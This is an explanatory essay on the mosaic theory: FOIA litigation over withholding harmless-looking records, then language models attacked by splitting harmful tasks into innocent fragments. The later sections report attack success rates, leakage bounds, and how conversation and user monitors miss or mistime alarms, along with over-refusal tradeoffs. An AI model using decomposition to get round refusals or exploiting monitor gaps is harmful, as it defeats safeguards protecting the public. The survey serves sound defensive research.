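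Critics doubt the stated reason. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the office had already lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation. The testing reports describe faults in expensive weapons, which might help an enemy but could also embarrass the department. Outsiders can't tell from the Pentagon's general reference to AI whether it wanted to keep information from an enemy or to avoid embarrassment.

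The concern is reasonable. If AI reduces the work of compiling from years to hours, withholding only the finished compilation gains very little time, and Quist's advice to protect the components becomes more persuasive. But that advice was about what to release, and these reports were already public. Anyone could have copied them during the past 25 years, so the restriction can do little for them, though it might protect future reports. POGO found many of the old reports still on the Pentagon's site on August 17, with only the links removed, and has since posted an archive.

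Officials can also create a sensitive compilation by accident. The Information Security Oversight Office's March 2026 notice bars federal employees from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems connected to the internet, but it does not address compilation. An employee could comply with it, give a public chatbot only uncontrolled items such as the four radar notices, and receive a reply that identifies the May 10 gap.

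## The mosaic theory in freedom-of-information cases

An agency that relies on the mosaic theory withholds a piece of information because somebody else might combine it with other pieces to complete the whole. In the radar example, the agency would refuse a request for Birch's maintenance notice because an adversary might already have Cedar's. An official who classifies a compilation under section 1.7(e), by contrast, keeps the compilation secret but leaves its parts unclassified.

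Jaffer (2010) observes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world. It becomes controversial when the government uses the theory to justify withholding records it would otherwise have to release. In court, the argument is mostly about how much proof a judge should require.

### How an agency makes the claim

When an agency refuses a request, the requester can sue, and the agency must prove that an exemption applies. It files an affidavit in which an official explains under oath what harm disclosure would cause. It usually adds a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. In a mosaic case, the official may accept that the item looks harmless on its own, but explains what it would help an adversary work out when combined with other information.

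The judge can accept the affidavit, demand a more detailed one, or read the record in private (in camera inspection). The requester has to argue about a document without seeing it. Schulhofer writes in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* that some judges accept the affidavit and the index under seal, so the requester can't read the agency's description either.

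Congress intended judges to check these claims properly. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court had ruled that FOIA did not let judges review classification decisions. Congress overturned that ruling the next year and told judges to decide for themselves whether records "are in fact properly classified". President Ford vetoed the bill and proposed that judges uphold any classification with a reasonable basis, but Congress overrode him. But the committee that settled the text expected judges to give "substantial weight" to agencies' affidavits. Schulhofer concludes that most courts now apply roughly the test that Congress rejected. Perlin (2020) writes in *Defense and Deference* that courts find an affidavit sufficient if it is logical and plausible.

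It is easy to make a mosaic claim plausible. Let $K$ be everything the adversary already knows, $x$ the requested item and $s$ the secret. Releasing the item does harm to the extent that it raises the adversary's confidence in the secret:

$$\Pr(s\mid K,x)-\Pr(s\mid K).$$

If $x$ is a complete war plan, the difference is large for almost any $K$. If $x$ looks harmless, the difference depends mainly on $K$, which nobody in the courtroom knows. One can also invent a $K$ that makes almost any item revealing. For instance, a department's total payroll reveals one person's salary to a reader who already knows all the others. An official can therefore nearly always say truthfully that an item *could* complete a picture, and a judge who requires only that has little left to decide.

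### From a secrecy agreement to public records

Judges first wrote about mosaics in cases outside FOIA. *United States v. Marchetti* (1972) concerned a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement and wanted to write about the agency. A federal appeals court upheld an order that he submit his writings for review before publication. It reasoned that judges should not review classification decisions, because an item that looks trivial to an outsider may be important to someone who knows the context.

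In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's interception of their messages. The government would not confirm whose messages it had acquired, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the refusal. The court compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic, in which analysts fit together thousands of harmless-looking pieces. A foreign government that knew whose messages the agency had acquired might learn what interested American intelligence.

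*Halkin* involved the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. Schulhofer stresses that this privilege is much stronger than Exemption 1. The privilege shields anything that a high official certifies as too sensitive, and a court may have to dismiss the whole case as a result. Under FOIA, an agency must justify withholding each section of a document and release any harmless part that it can reasonably separate. The reasoning in *Marchetti* and *Halkin* came from disputes in which the government had more power to keep information secret than FOIA gives it.

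The D.C. Circuit nevertheless used similar reasoning in a FOIA case, *Halperin v. CIA* (1980). The requesters wanted to know how much the CIA had paid in legal fees. According to Schulhofer, the court acknowledged that there was no apparent way for the figures to endanger national security. It still let the CIA withhold them because they might be a piece of a jigsaw puzzle that helped someone identify a covert transaction.

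The Supreme Court endorsed this approach in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The CIA had withheld the names of some researchers in a behaviour modification programme and their institutions, relying on Exemption 3 and a statute that required its director to protect intelligence sources and methods. The Court deferred to the director because he knew "the whole picture", which judges did not. The Court also let the CIA withhold the institutions' names because readers could use them to identify the researchers, much as they could use XYZ's telephone number to work out its employees' speciality.

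The requesters in *Sims* argued that the CIA had already named many of the institutions, so it could not object to naming the rest. The Court rejected this argument because a government may release some information deliberately, to send a message to allies or adversaries. This is sensible, but earlier releases can also count against requesters. If they give an adversary more pieces to combine, they strengthen the agency's mosaic argument against the next release.

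### The closed deportation hearings

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government applied the mosaic theory to people it had arrested. According to ACLU-NJ's *North Jersey Media Group, et al. v. Ashcroft, et al*, Chief Immigration Judge Michael Creppy ordered on September 21 that all deportation hearings in "special interest" cases be closed to the press and public. These were cases in which the FBI had not yet cleared the person of connections to terrorism. Immigration judges had previously presumed that hearings should be open and decided case by case whether to close them.

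Newspapers challenged the order in two federal appeals courts, and in 2002 the courts reached opposite conclusions. Both cases concerned a First Amendment right to attend hearings, not a FOIA request, but the government made the same mosaic argument, that terrorist groups would combine small facts from many hearings.

In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, a panel of the Sixth Circuit ruled unanimously against the order, warning that "Democracies die behind closed doors" (quoted in Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2002). The panel did not deny that terrorists might combine facts in this way, but it objected that the argument had no obvious limit, since the government could use it to close any public hearing, including a criminal trial.

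In *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, the Third Circuit upheld the order by two votes to one. In passages quoted by Just Security, the court reasoned that what the government disclosed at a hearing might help terrorists change their behaviour and avoid detection, and that what it did not disclose might also help them, because it could show what investigators had yet to discover.

The second point describes a real form of inference. If prosecutors describe everything they know about a terrorist cell and never mention its safe house, the cell can guess that they haven't found it. But a gang can make the same kind of guess from any public trial of one of its members, which supports the Sixth Circuit's worry that the argument has no limit.

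The Reporters Committee also reports the argument that judges could have dealt with the danger by sealing particular hearings. That would have protected the most sensitive ones while restricting public access much less. Some risk would have remained, since closing one hearing and opening the next suggests which case matters more. The challengers' ACLU lawyers failed to persuade the Third Circuit to rehear the New Jersey case. The Supreme Court declined to take it in May 2003, which left the two rulings in conflict.

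### A request for the names of detainees

The Center for National Security Studies and other public interest groups had read press reports of people detained without charge and kept from their lawyers. In October 2001 they used FOIA to request the name, citizenship and lawyer of each person the government was holding, along with the dates of arrest and release, the places of arrest and detention, and the reasons for the detention. The D.C. Circuit's *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003) describes three groups of detainees.

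| Group | Number | What the Justice Department withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Held for immigration violations | Over 700 | Names, lawyers, places of arrest and detention, release dates |
| Held on federal criminal charges | 134 | Citizenship, dates and places of arrest and detention, release dates |
| Held as material witnesses | Not disclosed | Everything requested |

A material witness is someone whom a judge allows the government to hold because that person has information relevant to a criminal case.

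The department mainly relied on Exemption 7(A), which covers law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings". It submitted affidavits from James Reynolds, who ran its terrorism section, and Dale Watson of the FBI. They predicted that terrorists would intimidate detainees or stop communicating with them, plant false evidence, and be able to map the investigation from the full list of names.

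The trial judge ordered the department to release the names of the detainees and their lawyers, but let any detainee opt out. She ruled that an agency could make a mosaic argument only under Exemption 1, because Exemption 7(A) required an individual assessment of each disclosure. But she let the department withhold the dates and places of arrest, accepting that they would be valuable to anyone looking for patterns.

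#### Why the majority deferred

The appeals court voted two to one to reverse the order to release the names. Judge Sentelle held for the majority that deference depends on the danger from disclosure, whichever exemption the agency claims. He reasoned that if judges defer to the CIA about intelligence sources, they should also defer to counterterrorism officials about an investigation. He wrote that the judiciary was "in an extremely poor position to second-guess" officials' predictions of harm.

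He accepted that one detainee's name might look trivial. But the groups wanted every name, and terrorist organisations could compare the full list with what they knew of their members' whereabouts around September 11 to learn which places and people investigators had concentrated on and which members they had missed. Dates and places of arrest would add a chronology. The court also let the department withhold the lawyers' names, because reporters could contact the lawyers and compile a list of their clients.

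The majority answered the objection that terrorists already knew which of their members were in custody. It reasoned that terrorists might not know about someone the government had held briefly, released and continued to watch. They would be even less likely to know about an outsider, such as an acquaintance from a mosque, whom agents had detained for what he might know.

This went further than *Sims*, where a statute required the CIA director to protect intelligence sources. In the detainee case, the department relied on an ordinary law enforcement exemption, and no official had to show that the names met the conditions for classification.

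#### What the dissent wanted explained

Judge Tatel, in dissent, agreed that the department could probably justify withholding some of the information. He objected that it had treated all the detainees, and all the facts about them, the same way.

Reynolds had acknowledged that some detainees turned out to be innocent and to have no useful information. Tatel asked how their names could help terrorists map anything. The majority suggested that they might be acquaintances of the hijackers, but Tatel replied that if some were, Reynolds should say so under oath. The number of dangerous detainees also seemed small. The government last published a tally in November 2001, when it counted 1,182 detainees. When the groups sued the following month, the government had charged one of them in connection with the attacks and 108 with any federal crime, mostly fraud.

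He also considered the requested items separately. Reynolds had sworn that names, dates and places of arrest would together reveal the direction of the investigation, but had not explained whether names and dates would do so without places, or whether dates would do so alone. Reynolds had given no reason for withholding release dates, although arrest and release dates together would show the public how long the government had held people.

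Tatel even doubted that the complete list would give an accurate picture of the investigation, because agents had questioned many people without detaining them. If agents had detained two people in Detroit but questioned a thousand in Chicago, the list would mislead terrorists into thinking that the investigation was focused on Detroit.

The department had also announced the names of some suspects, including José Padilla, and the dates and places of their arrests. Its lawyers said these disclosures were strategic. Tatel thought this might well be true, but he said that courts owe deference to experts' sworn explanations rather than to reasons lawyers offer later. If the reason was sensitive, an official could have given it to the judges in private. He also pointed out that Watson's affidavit, written for the deportation cases, dealt with the danger of airing evidence at a hearing, which nobody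 had requested here.

#### Weighing the two opinions

Tatel's approach is more useful because he considers each item separately and connects it to a particular inference. Someone could infer very little about where investigators were looking from release dates without names. The majority's reasoning is much more convincing for a complete table of names, dates and places, but a court can accept it for the whole table and still order the release of individual columns.

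His argument about innocent detainees is weaker than it looks. Suppose the department published only the names of everyone it had cleared. A terrorist group that knew agents had detained two of its associates could check the list. If only one of them was on it, the group would suspect that the other was still useful to investigators. The omission would reveal information in the same way as a database auditor's refusal to answer a query. The department could reduce this risk by withholding some harmless names as well, as statistical agencies hide extra cells in a table, but the risk doesn't justify withholding every name.

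On January 12, 2004, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Detainee names stay secret to protect 'national security'*, 2004). The appeals court majority had repeated the department's statement that every detainee had access to a lawyer and could contact the press, but after the oral argument the department's own inspector general raised serious questions about those claims (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2003). Those questions don't show that the mosaic argument was wrong, but they illustrate why the groups wanted the names.

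### Could anyone prove a mosaic claim wrong?

The best-known criticism of the mosaic theory is David Pozen's 2005 note in the *Yale Law Journal*. Pozen considered the theory essentially valid but argued that agencies had applied it in unfalsifiable ways, and he called for closer judicial scrutiny.

The legal fees in *Halperin* show how difficult it is to rebut a mosaic claim. If a requester proves that the figures reveal nothing when combined with all public records, the CIA can reply that a foreign service has private records. If the requester asks which records, the CIA can reply that it does not know and must therefore be careful, so nothing the requester could find would count against the claim.

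An affidavit can avoid this problem by stating what secret the item would help to reveal, what other pieces an adversary would need, why the adversary probably has them, and how much this item would add. The official could give these details to the judge in private. The judge might then find that some of them are wrong, for example because the other pieces had never left the agency or a newspaper had already published the secret.

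Agencies have won without being so specific. Schulhofer says that mosaic arguments proliferated after *Halperin* and that courts usually accepted them, even when they were far-fetched. In 2005, one court let the CIA withhold its total budget for 1947. Another let it withhold daily intelligence briefings that President Johnson received in the 1960s. The Seventh Circuit went further and let the CIA withhold all the information it had taken from public sources. The court reasoned that whoever sorted the harmless items from the rest might miss a clue that a foreign intelligence service would notice.

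The Seventh Circuit's reasoning applies just as well to any other document, because an official can never rule out having missed a clue. Defense Media Network reports that Charles Davis, a journalism professor at the University of Missouri, also found that the government's mosaic claims were often too broad.

#### What judges don't know

The usual reply is that judges lack the knowledge to overrule an agency. Keith Anderson, in a law journal note on the detainee case, argues that courts should defer to law enforcement agencies' decisions. This argument clearly has some merit, because an intelligence officer who has studied a foreign service for years has a better idea of what that service knows than a judge who reads one affidavit. Wrongly releasing a record is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, since a court can order a release later but cannot take back a record that the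 public has seen.

But expertise about an adversary is a better reason to ask officials for an explanation than to accept their conclusion without one. Schulhofer also argues that officials have motives for secrecy unrelated to security, such as protecting their agency from embarrassment. Courts regularly call on outside experts to help decide technical disputes, and judges are used to finding compromises between competing interests. Officials may know more about the harm from disclosure, but they have no special expertise about the value of disclosure to the public.

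Perlin describes a case that supports his argument. In 1981, the *Washington Post* asked the Defense Department for records of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The dispute covered 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages. Seven years into the lawsuit, a court-appointed special master examined a sample and identified possible problems. The department then looked again and released many documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. It had not disclosed in its affidavits or index that this secret document was a news story. Someone outside the department had to read the file for the mistake to be noticed, but noticing it didn't require an understanding of foreign intelligence services.

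#### How often weak explanations succeed

Perlin tested whether the quality of an agency's explanation affects the outcome of Exemption 1 cases. Earlier researchers had looked at how courts discussed affidavits in their opinions, but Perlin examined the affidavits themselves and judged whether each was adequate. The courts in her study upheld the government's claims 76.2 per cent of the time even when its submissions were substandard. The quality of the submissions made no statistically significant difference to the outcome.

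The 76.2 per cent figure does not mean that the courts were wrong that often, because information can need protection even when the government explains the need badly. It is more worrying that the study found no relationship between the quality of an explanation and its success, since one would expect better explanations to succeed more often if judges were testing them. However, the study may have missed a modest effect, and because it covers Exemption 1 claims in general, it can't show whether judges treat mosaic claims more or less strictly than others. Perlin objects more to how superficially courts assess the government's reasons than to how often the government wins.

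She proposes that agencies state the probability that disclosure would damage national security. This would at least force officials to distinguish likely harms from conceivable ones, but the estimates would be hard to check. To find out whether damage given a 10 per cent probability occurs about 10 per cent of the time, someone would need to release many of the records and see how often damage followed. Agencies would withhold most of them, and if an adversary quietly used a released item, the damage might go unnoticed.

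### Release to one requester is release to everyone

In the detainee case, the requesters were civil liberties and press groups, but the court considered what al-Qaeda would do with the names. The court was right to do so under FOIA, because an agency can't give a record to one person on the condition that nobody else sees it.

The Supreme Court explained the reason in *National Archives v. Favish* (2004). Information disclosed under FOIA belongs to the general public, and the act does not provide for an order limiting access to the requester. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, calls it a fundamental principle of open government that a release to one requester is a release to the public. Senior FOIA officials have considered posting every released document online. This would change only how quickly other people found a document, though some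 journalists objected that it would ruin their chances of a scoop and discourage them from using the act.

An agency therefore can't use several tools available to the designer of a military database, such as clearances, limits on what each user sees, or an operator who questions callers.

The relevant coalition is everyone who can read the released record. To check each new request against past releases, the agency would need a single history of everything it had released, and ideally of everything other agencies had released too. It might then have to refuse a harmless request from a student because of records it gave to a company ten years earlier.

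### From Operation Mosaic to AI

According to FindLaw's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, FBI director William Webster published an article in 1982 about an FBI test called "Operation Mosaic". He reviewed how someone could learn about sensitive FBI sources by combining harmless-looking information from one FOIA release with records from another time or with personal knowledge.

Ryan Shapiro, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied FBI investigations, later asked for records about the mosaic theory and the FBI's handling of FOIA cases. According to the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found that the FBI had not sufficiently explained its decisions, including how it had dealt with files it had first listed as responsive. The court did not reject the mosaic theory, but it sent part of the case back to the trial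 judge and required a fuller explanation from the FBI.

Another of Shapiro's lawsuits involved 58 FOIA requests. Lawfare reports that the disputed records included search slips and processing notes, which the FBI creates while answering a request. A search slip might show the existence of a file that the FBI's reply did not mention, and someone who collected many slips could look for such discrepancies. In 2017, Judge Randolph Moss ruled that the FBI could withhold these records when releasing them would let a skilled requester piece together protected information, but that it had to make that decision case by case.

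The Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2020) describes a ruling in which the FBI did better. The FBI had reviewed all of the documents for a possible mosaic effect, and its declaration described the pending investigations that disclosure might affect. The judge found that it had explained its reasons in detail and let it withhold the documents under Exemption 7(A). An agency can apparently make a mosaic argument specific enough for a court to examine, at least when it can point to particular investigations.

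Melanie Simmons, a statistician at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), argues in *Leaving the FOIA Window Open* that AI has made the mosaic effect much more dangerous. Her graduate thesis, written at the Center for Homeland Defense and Security, points out that Congress designed FOIA for paper records, whereas agencies now release large digital datasets that AI can combine to reveal information nobody meant to disclose. According to the center's summary, sophisticated requesters are already using lawsuits and bulk requests to reconstruct sensitive law enforcement databases. The summary doesn't name a database that anyone has reconstructed, so it is better evidence that this could happen than that it has happened.

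Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* describes Simmons's concern about the "blind requester" principle, under which people don't have to disclose why they want a record. Asking for their reasons would not solve the problem, because an adversary can use records that an honest journalist requested and published. Simmons works for an agency that must answer such requests and has an interest in releasing less, though this doesn't make her wrong about the technology.

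Her recommendations are more promising. She wants agencies to adapt existing federal data protection methods to FOIA and to use AI to assess the risk before releasing anything. Agencies are already testing AI for finding and redacting records. They could also give a program the relevant public information, ask it to infer a specified secret, and repeat the test with the requested item added. The change in its success rate would be a rough estimate of how much the item helps someone infer the secret, which is what a mosaic claim depends on. A judge could examine the result in private.

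A failed test would not prove that an item was safe, because a foreign service might have a better program or other information. But officials would have to name the secret before the test, and the result might sometimes weaken their case, because withholding the requested item protects very little if the program can infer the secret without it. AI can make a mosaic claim more plausible by helping adversaries combine scattered records, or less plausible by showing that they can already infer the secret from the records they have.

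## Language models that receive a harmful task in pieces

Before releasing a document, a records officer can check what the agency has already released. A model that uses a stateless defence to decide what to refuse has no such record and judges each request alone. When a user splits a harmful task into several queries, the harm comes from combining the answers, which the user can do where the developer can't see it.

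Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker gains this way. From 4,800 candidates they kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions that strong models usually refuse and weak, unrestricted models usually get wrong. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3 per cent correctly, because it refused almost all of them. When a weak model asked GPT-5 for the information in pieces and combined the replies, it got 50.6 per cent right. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figure rose from 3.0 to 46.0 per cent. Some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, but the increase is too large to be luck. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

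Better models may make the problem worse, because they give fuller answers to innocent-looking questions. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, tested this with 600 harmful aims, changing only the model that answered the pieces. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the combined answers from larger models were often more useful for the harmful aim. Language models judged the answers, and some pairs of judges agreed poorly, so the results are better evidence of how the answering models rank than of how dangerous any answer was.

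### From content filter to security problem

Developers first treated refusal mainly as a problem of recognising harmful text. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argued that refusal is a computer security problem, and gave two reasons why a filter alone can't solve it.

Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether its behaviour is permitted. A filter that judges generated code by what the code would do must therefore sometimes be wrong. Glukhov and his co-authors accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it concerns idealised ones with unlimited memory.

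Their second reason matters more here because it would hold even for a filter that never misjudged a text. A user who knows how the parts of a forbidden text fit together can ask for them in separate conversations, provided each part is permissible on its own. Glukhov and his co-authors called such requests "mosaic prompts". A developer could allow only inputs and outputs from an approved list, but the model would then lose most of its usefulness. They recommended that developers manage the risk with ordinary security tools, such as access controls and user monitoring.

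#### A bound on what the answers leak

A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, drew on differential privacy and related work to measure the leak. Suppose an adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question. Let $p_0$ be the adversary's confidence in the right answer before talking to the model, and $p_1$ the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

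With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 counts as only 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but after the second the adversary knows little more than before.

If a filter keeps the expected leakage from any single answer to at most $\varepsilon$, then the expected leakage from $k$ answers is at most

$$k\varepsilon+\sum_{j=2}^{k}d_j,$$

where $d_j$ measures how strongly the $j$th exchange depends on the earlier ones, given the true answer to the forbidden question. The sum is zero if the replies are independent in this sense. Leaks then add up in the same way as privacy losses.

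The mosaic effect appears in the dependence term. Suppose someone tosses two coins and the forbidden fact is whether they match. Either result alone reveals nothing about whether they match, so $\varepsilon$ can be zero, but the two results together reveal the answer. The whole leak is then in the dependence term, which a filter that checks only single answers cannot control.

To use the bound, a developer must also specify the forbidden question and the range of what an adversary might already know. The filter does not use earlier questions and answers, because the adversary may start a new conversation for each question.

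Glukhov and colleagues describe one filter that keeps each answer within the leakage limit $\varepsilon$. It returns the model's real reply with probability $t$ and an empty one otherwise, where $t$ is $\varepsilon$ divided by the largest expected leakage from any single reply, capped at 1. Suppose a developer wants to limit the total leakage from 20 independent answers to 1, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. If the most revealing reply would leak 0.5, then $t$ is 0.1, and the filter blanks nine replies in ten on average.

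Honest users lose the same nine in ten replies wherever the developer applies the filter. Glukhov and colleagues also derive an upper limit on usefulness for any filter that meets the leakage bound. The limit is higher when an honest user's question has little to do with the forbidden one, so people working on closely related subjects could lose the most.

The calculation depends heavily on what the developer assumes about the adversary. If the possible adversaries include someone who lacks only one piece, a single reply could leak almost everything, so $t$ has to be very small.

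### Why a model needs the history

In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) work out what a model must remember to be both safe and useful. They treat a conversation as a game with a fixed number of messages. The user has either a harmful or a harmless aim, which the model can't see, and the model answers or refuses each message. The model fails if the conversation as a whole serves a harmful aim, even if each exchange is harmless on its own.

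Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces, A, B and C, and no one or two of them are dangerous. One user mentions A in the first message and B in the second, then asks for C. Another user mentions D and E, then asks for C in exactly the same words for a harmless project. La Malfa and colleagues call C an ambiguous fragment if it meets three conditions:

1. In the harmless conversation, answering C is useful, and refusing it makes the conversation worthless to the user.
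2. In the harmful conversation, answering C completes the task and refusing it prevents that, whatever the model replied to the other messages.
3. C is harmless in isolation, whatever the reply.

A stateless model receives only C in both conversations, so it has to answer with the same probability, $p$, in both. The harmful task then succeeds with probability $p$. To guarantee that it never succeeds, $p$ has to be zero, which means the honest user never gets an answer either. The main theorem is that if an ambiguous fragment exists, no stateless model can guarantee zero failures and still be useful in the harmless conversation.

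The second condition limits the theorem to cases where no earlier refusal would have helped, for example because the harmful user already had A and B. If that user needed the model to supply all three pieces, the model could always refuse A and safely give C to everyone. That would help the people who need C but deny A to those who need it.

A model that retains only the last few messages has the same problem. If the user mentions A and B at the start of a twenty-message conversation and the model retains only the last ten messages, the harmful and harmless conversations can look identical when the request for C arrives. La Malfa and colleagues show that no fixed window of recent prompts is enough in general, because the decisive message may come before the window, however long it is.

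### The watchman

A model could keep the whole conversation, but it only needs the parts that affect whether the next answer is safe. La Malfa and colleagues call a running summary of those parts a watchman. If $x_t$ is the new message and $y_{t-1}$ the model's previous reply, the watchman updates its summary by a fixed rule:

$$W_t=\delta_t(W_{t-1},\,y_{t-1},\,x_t).$$

In the example, the summary could be a list of the harmful pieces that have appeared so far. After A and B, the list contains both, and the model refuses C. After D and E, the list is empty, and the model answers C.

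La Malfa and colleagues prove that such a model can avoid every failure and still help honest users, under four assumptions. The watchman must never give the same summary to a history in which answering could lead to harm and one in which it could not. Refusing every message must never complete a harmful task. Any answer an honest user needs must be safe to give. If honest users with the same summary ask the same thing, one reply must be useful to all of them.

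The proof starts from the last message the model answered. The watchman must have marked the history as safe at that point, meaning that answering and then refusing every later message could not lead to harm. The model did this, so the conversation is not a failure.

The third assumption is the hardest to accept. A safety researcher may have a good reason to ask for A, B and C in the same words as an attacker, and then no summary of the conversation can tell the two people apart. The conversation also has to contain whatever makes the answer dangerous, because a monitor can't record knowledge the user never mentions.

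#### How large the summary has to be

A monitor that keeps only a summary of the conversation may need an enormous number of possible summaries to always detect correctly whether a user has completed a harmful task. With $m$ relevant pieces, a user may have mentioned any of $2^m$ combinations. La Malfa and colleagues construct a game in which each combination needs its own summary, because for any two combinations, some later messages would complete a harmful task after one but not after the other. Three pieces need 8 summaries, and 100 pieces need about $10^{30}$.

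The monitor needs to store only the current summary, not every possible one. That summary takes $m$ yes-or-no marks, which fit in 13 bytes for 100 pieces. In practice, it is harder to know which pieces to mark.

Their other lower bound is on the work needed to check a new message. Suppose the watchman has kept $N$ items and can test only one selection of them at a time to see whether it completes something harmful when combined with the new message. If exactly one selection might be harmful and nothing indicates which, the watchman may have to test all $2^N$. For 20 items, that is 1,048,576 tests. The number of tests still grows exponentially if the watchman chooses them at random and accepts some errors.

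Auditing yes-or-no totals is hard only if certain problems have no fast solution, as most computer scientists believe. This bound holds whether or not that is true, but only when the tests reveal nothing about how harmful selections are related. If adding items can never make a harmful selection harmless, one test of all the items together is enough. Harmful tasks often seem to work this way, since extra pieces rarely hinder someone who has the necessary ones.

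#### Learning from examples

A large number of summaries doesn't make a monitor hard to train either. La Malfa and colleagues show that a program can efficiently learn the rule in their $2^m$ construction from histories labelled safe or unsafe.

A monitoring program can do well on typical conversation histories and still miss a rare harmful one, which an attacker may deliberately aim for. If the monitor wrongly marks an unsafe history as safe at a worst-case rate of $\delta$ per message, the chance of failure over $N$ messages can be as high as $N\delta$. A rate of 1 per cent in a conversation of 20 messages guarantees only that the model fails at most 20 per cent of the time. The loss of usefulness from false alarms grows more slowly. If the monitor wrongly marks as unsafe 5 per cent of the histories where honest users need help, the model keeps at least 95 per cent of its usefulness, provided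 that its total usefulness is the sum of its usefulness at each message.

Training a model only to avoid failures can make it useless, because refusing every request is a perfect strategy in a game that scores only safety. La Malfa and colleagues therefore look for the most helpful model among those that never fail.

### Monitors that follow one conversation

A developer can train the model itself to refuse when a conversation becomes dangerous. La Malfa and colleagues did this with three open models by training an attacker and a defender against each other. They then tested each defender against the original, untrained attacker. The WildMosaic test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless tasks they kept out of training. WildJailbreak is an older collection by other researchers.

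| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded, before and after training | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | WildMosaic | 17.0% → 7.7% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 | WildMosaic | 63.0% → 48.5% | 0.0% → 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | WildMosaic | 7.5% → 4.6% | 0.0% → 5.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | WildJailbreak | 15.4% → 7.3% | 1.4% → 6.7% |
| Gemma 4 | WildJailbreak | 42.1% → 36.2% | 0.1% → 10.6% |

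Training cut successful attacks on Qwen by more than half and, on new tasks of the same kind, caused almost no additional unnecessary refusals. Gemma improved less, and its unnecessary refusals rose much more. On WildJailbreak, it refused about one in ten harmless requests and still let through more than a third of the attacks. For Qwen and Gemma, another copy of the original model judged whether each attack had succeeded, so the judge may have missed some of the same things as the defender.

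Alternatively, a separate program can read the conversation and raise an alarm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 configurations of such monitors on simulated transcripts in which an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, carries out a user's requests. Each monitor gave the conversation a suspicion score as it went along. The researchers wanted an alarm to come after the agent first committed to something harmful, but before it completed the user's goal. These are the results for four monitors that ran on Gemma 4, each with a limit of 10 per cent on false alarms:

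| What the monitor reads and judges | Attacks flagged at any point | Attacks first flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, judging the intent of the requests | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages that a first program picks out as suspicious | 93.2% | 49.5% |

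The history clearly helps, but the stateless monitor in the first row does surprisingly well, even though La Malfa and colleagues' theorem seems to rule out such a defence. This is probably because many of these tasks aren't made of ambiguous fragments. Pramod and colleagues found that the agent often did something plainly harmful several requests before the final one, and a monitor can recognise such an action without knowing what led to it.

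Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often while the agent was taking preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The timing scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each monitor's alarm threshold using the test data. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the Gemma monitors' timing scores fell by an average of about 12 percentage points.

A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent is high for a public service. If 10 conversations in 10,000 are attacks, a monitor that flags 95.6 per cent of attacks catches nine or ten of them, but may also flag 999 harmless conversations. A reviewer would have to read about 100 harmless conversations for every attack caught.

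Monitors also sometimes raise alarms when the agent has already refused. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these conversations. A company might want to know about a user who made such a request, but the alarm isn't needed to stop the agent.

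*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) instead describes a program that adds up risk over a dialogue. It tracks how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model has become more compliant. A simple weighted average of these signals had an AUC of about 0.60, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. An AUC of 0.60 means that a random harmful conversation received a higher score than a random harmless one about 60 per cent of the time.

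A trained version of the program reached an AUC of 0.919 on 972 conversations that included attacks written by people, although it had learned only from synthetic ones. But Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier that reads the whole transcript, reached 0.997 on the same conversations. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so a program could score well partly by recognising the source. Mishra and colleagues had found a similar shortcut in an older dataset for testing whether a program can tell gradual attacks from direct ones. Every gradual attack had three user messages and every direct attack had one, so counting messages gave a perfect score. An AUC also doesn't show how many harmless conversations the program would flag at a particular threshold.

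### Monitors that follow one user

A conversation monitor loses its history when the user starts a new chat, so Brown and colleagues built a monitor that covers all of a user's sessions.

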